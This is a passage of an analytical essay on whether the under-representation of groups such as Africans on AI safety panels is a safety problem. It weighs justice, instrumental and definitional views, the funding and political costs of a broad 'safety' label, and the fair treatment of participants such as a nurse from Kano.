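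The correct panel is the hardest case for the claim that unequal representation is always a safety problem. If the panel's findings cover every serious harm to Africans, and governments act on them, nothing is wrong under either the definitional or the instrumental view. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* could still object, because it makes participation part of safety, but by that definition people could be "unsafe" without being in any danger. The sense that something is still wrong is better evidence for the justice view.

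But that view has to explain which panels people have a right to sit on. Landlocked countries suffer no injustice if a panel on tsunamis has none of their scientists. The same is true of a panel that estimates how much a model would help a terrorist, but deciding how much of that risk is acceptable means choosing on behalf of everybody who bears it. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment proposed dividing the work roughly this way. The UN would produce broad reports with governments deeply involved, which would give the findings political legitimacy, while a separate body would publish a yearly assessment of only the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie warned that a UN process led purely by scientists might dilute its coverage of risk without gaining legitimacy.

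The case also assumes something that nobody could know before the panel reports. Until then, the absence of some groups from a panel is a reason to doubt that it has noticed everything, as in the hypothetical example of the chatbot in Kano. Even once it reports, its findings might be accurate but answer too few questions.

A diverse panel that misses a catastrophe poses the opposite problem. Proponents of the justice view must admit that a fair procedure can end in disaster, and say how much extra danger people may accept for fairness. Proponents of the instrumental view have to avoid judging by hindsight. If a change of members cut the chance of missing the danger from 30% to 10%, it was a good change even if the panel still missed it. The definitional view correctly counts the result as a failure but offers little help in deciding who should have been on the panel.

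### What the label brings and what it costs

Funding is the most obvious reason to use the "safety" label. AlgorithmWatch reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that OpenAI has offered grants since 2023. A group in Lagos that audits lenders might hope for a share. But OpenAI meant its grants for technical work on "superhuman AI systems", so calling the audit "safety" would not make it eligible. The group might have to claim that its results apply to future superintelligence, even if it didn't believe this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this kind of gatekeeping between two papers with similar experiments, which differ only in whether the researchers relate them to future systems.

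A broad definition of AI safety can also bring in more expertise. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, objects that a focus on extinction sidelines safety and systems engineers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* argues that the knowledge needed to prevent harm often lies outside AI companies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also warn that a narrow definition lets developers talk about safety while resisting regulation of their current products.

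Stephen Casper, a technical safety researcher, thinks the wide label could also help prevent catastrophes. He argues in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term* that laws against discriminatory AI would establish audits and procedures that could later slow the release of a dangerous model. He was responding to Paul Christiano, who worried that people annoyed by overcautious chatbots would turn against alignment research. Casper is more worried that safety researchers dismiss people who work on present harms, whom he sees as natural allies. One reader replied that safety researchers should instead keep their distance from "AI bias" campaigners to win over the engineers who build AI.

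*We are fighting a shared battle*, another forum post, defends the coalition by arguing that the same actors cause both kinds of harm and that broadly the same actions would reduce them. The second claim holds for independent audits and legal liability, but less so for specific rules. For example, a limit on the computing power used for training would not help the traders.

Calling unequal representation a safety problem makes the word "safety" less precise. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that the term has spread to both milder harms and new kinds of harm, judged against a definition from safety science. Yet in *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) also traces the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which includes discrimination among the harms, to conventional safety science. Appealing to safety science therefore doesn't settle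 which harms the word should cover.

Political opponents can also attack a broad term by focusing on the most controversial thing it covers. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* reported in 2024 that someone at a meeting of White House advisers feared that combining content moderation with the risk of bioweapons would make all safety work look like "woke AI". *Alignment and safety part one* says that the Trump administration and technology interests have since used this association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post, compares safety advocates to an astronomer who warns of an approaching asteroid and then campaigns about zoning. The post is about politics unrelated to AI. A biased lending system is related to AI, but a hostile politician may not make that distinction.

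Britain's experience shows that calling an issue a safety problem does little to protect work on it. In January 2024 its AI Safety Institute used the broad language of the sociotechnical approach. When it became the AI Security Institute thirteen months later, the UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent reported in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned". But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. If that was accurate, bias had never been a large part of the work, and campaigners had mostly lost a promise to address it.

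The safety label is most useful to people whose work already resembles what safety funders pay for, such as testing safeguards in Hausa. It is less useful to the traders in the credit case, who need a regulator with the power to inspect the lender's software. They could demand one on grounds of consumer protection or equal treatment, whether or not their problem is called a safety problem.

### Valuing people for what they notice

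Even if including more people makes AI safer, there is a moral objection to justifying their inclusion that way. If a safety panel invites a nurse from Kano because the nurse may spot a mistranslation, it treats the nurse as a tool for finding errors. The reason for the invitation disappears once an AI judge can find the same mistake for less money. People who had relied on the safety argument for inclusion would then have no answer to those who wanted to end it.

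The reply is that valuing people for their knowledge doesn't mean valuing them only for that. A hospital hires a surgeon for skill and still owes the surgeon fair pay and respect. Likewise, a campaigner can appeal to a minister's concern about accidents by arguing that local testers prevent them, while also believing that the testers' community has a right to be heard. The testers can get their seats even if the minister doesn't share that belief.

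This reply works only if the campaigner states both reasons. Someone who argues from safety alone in effect agrees that the seats should be removed if the tests stop finding faults. The terms of the invitation matter too. Lehuedé mentions Kenyan workers who were paid less than $2 an hour to label data for AI systems and had to look at distressing material. Their work was useful to developers, but being useful in that way is not representation. The nurse from Kano would be in a better position with proper pay, the right to publish a disagreement and a vote on what the panel tests next.
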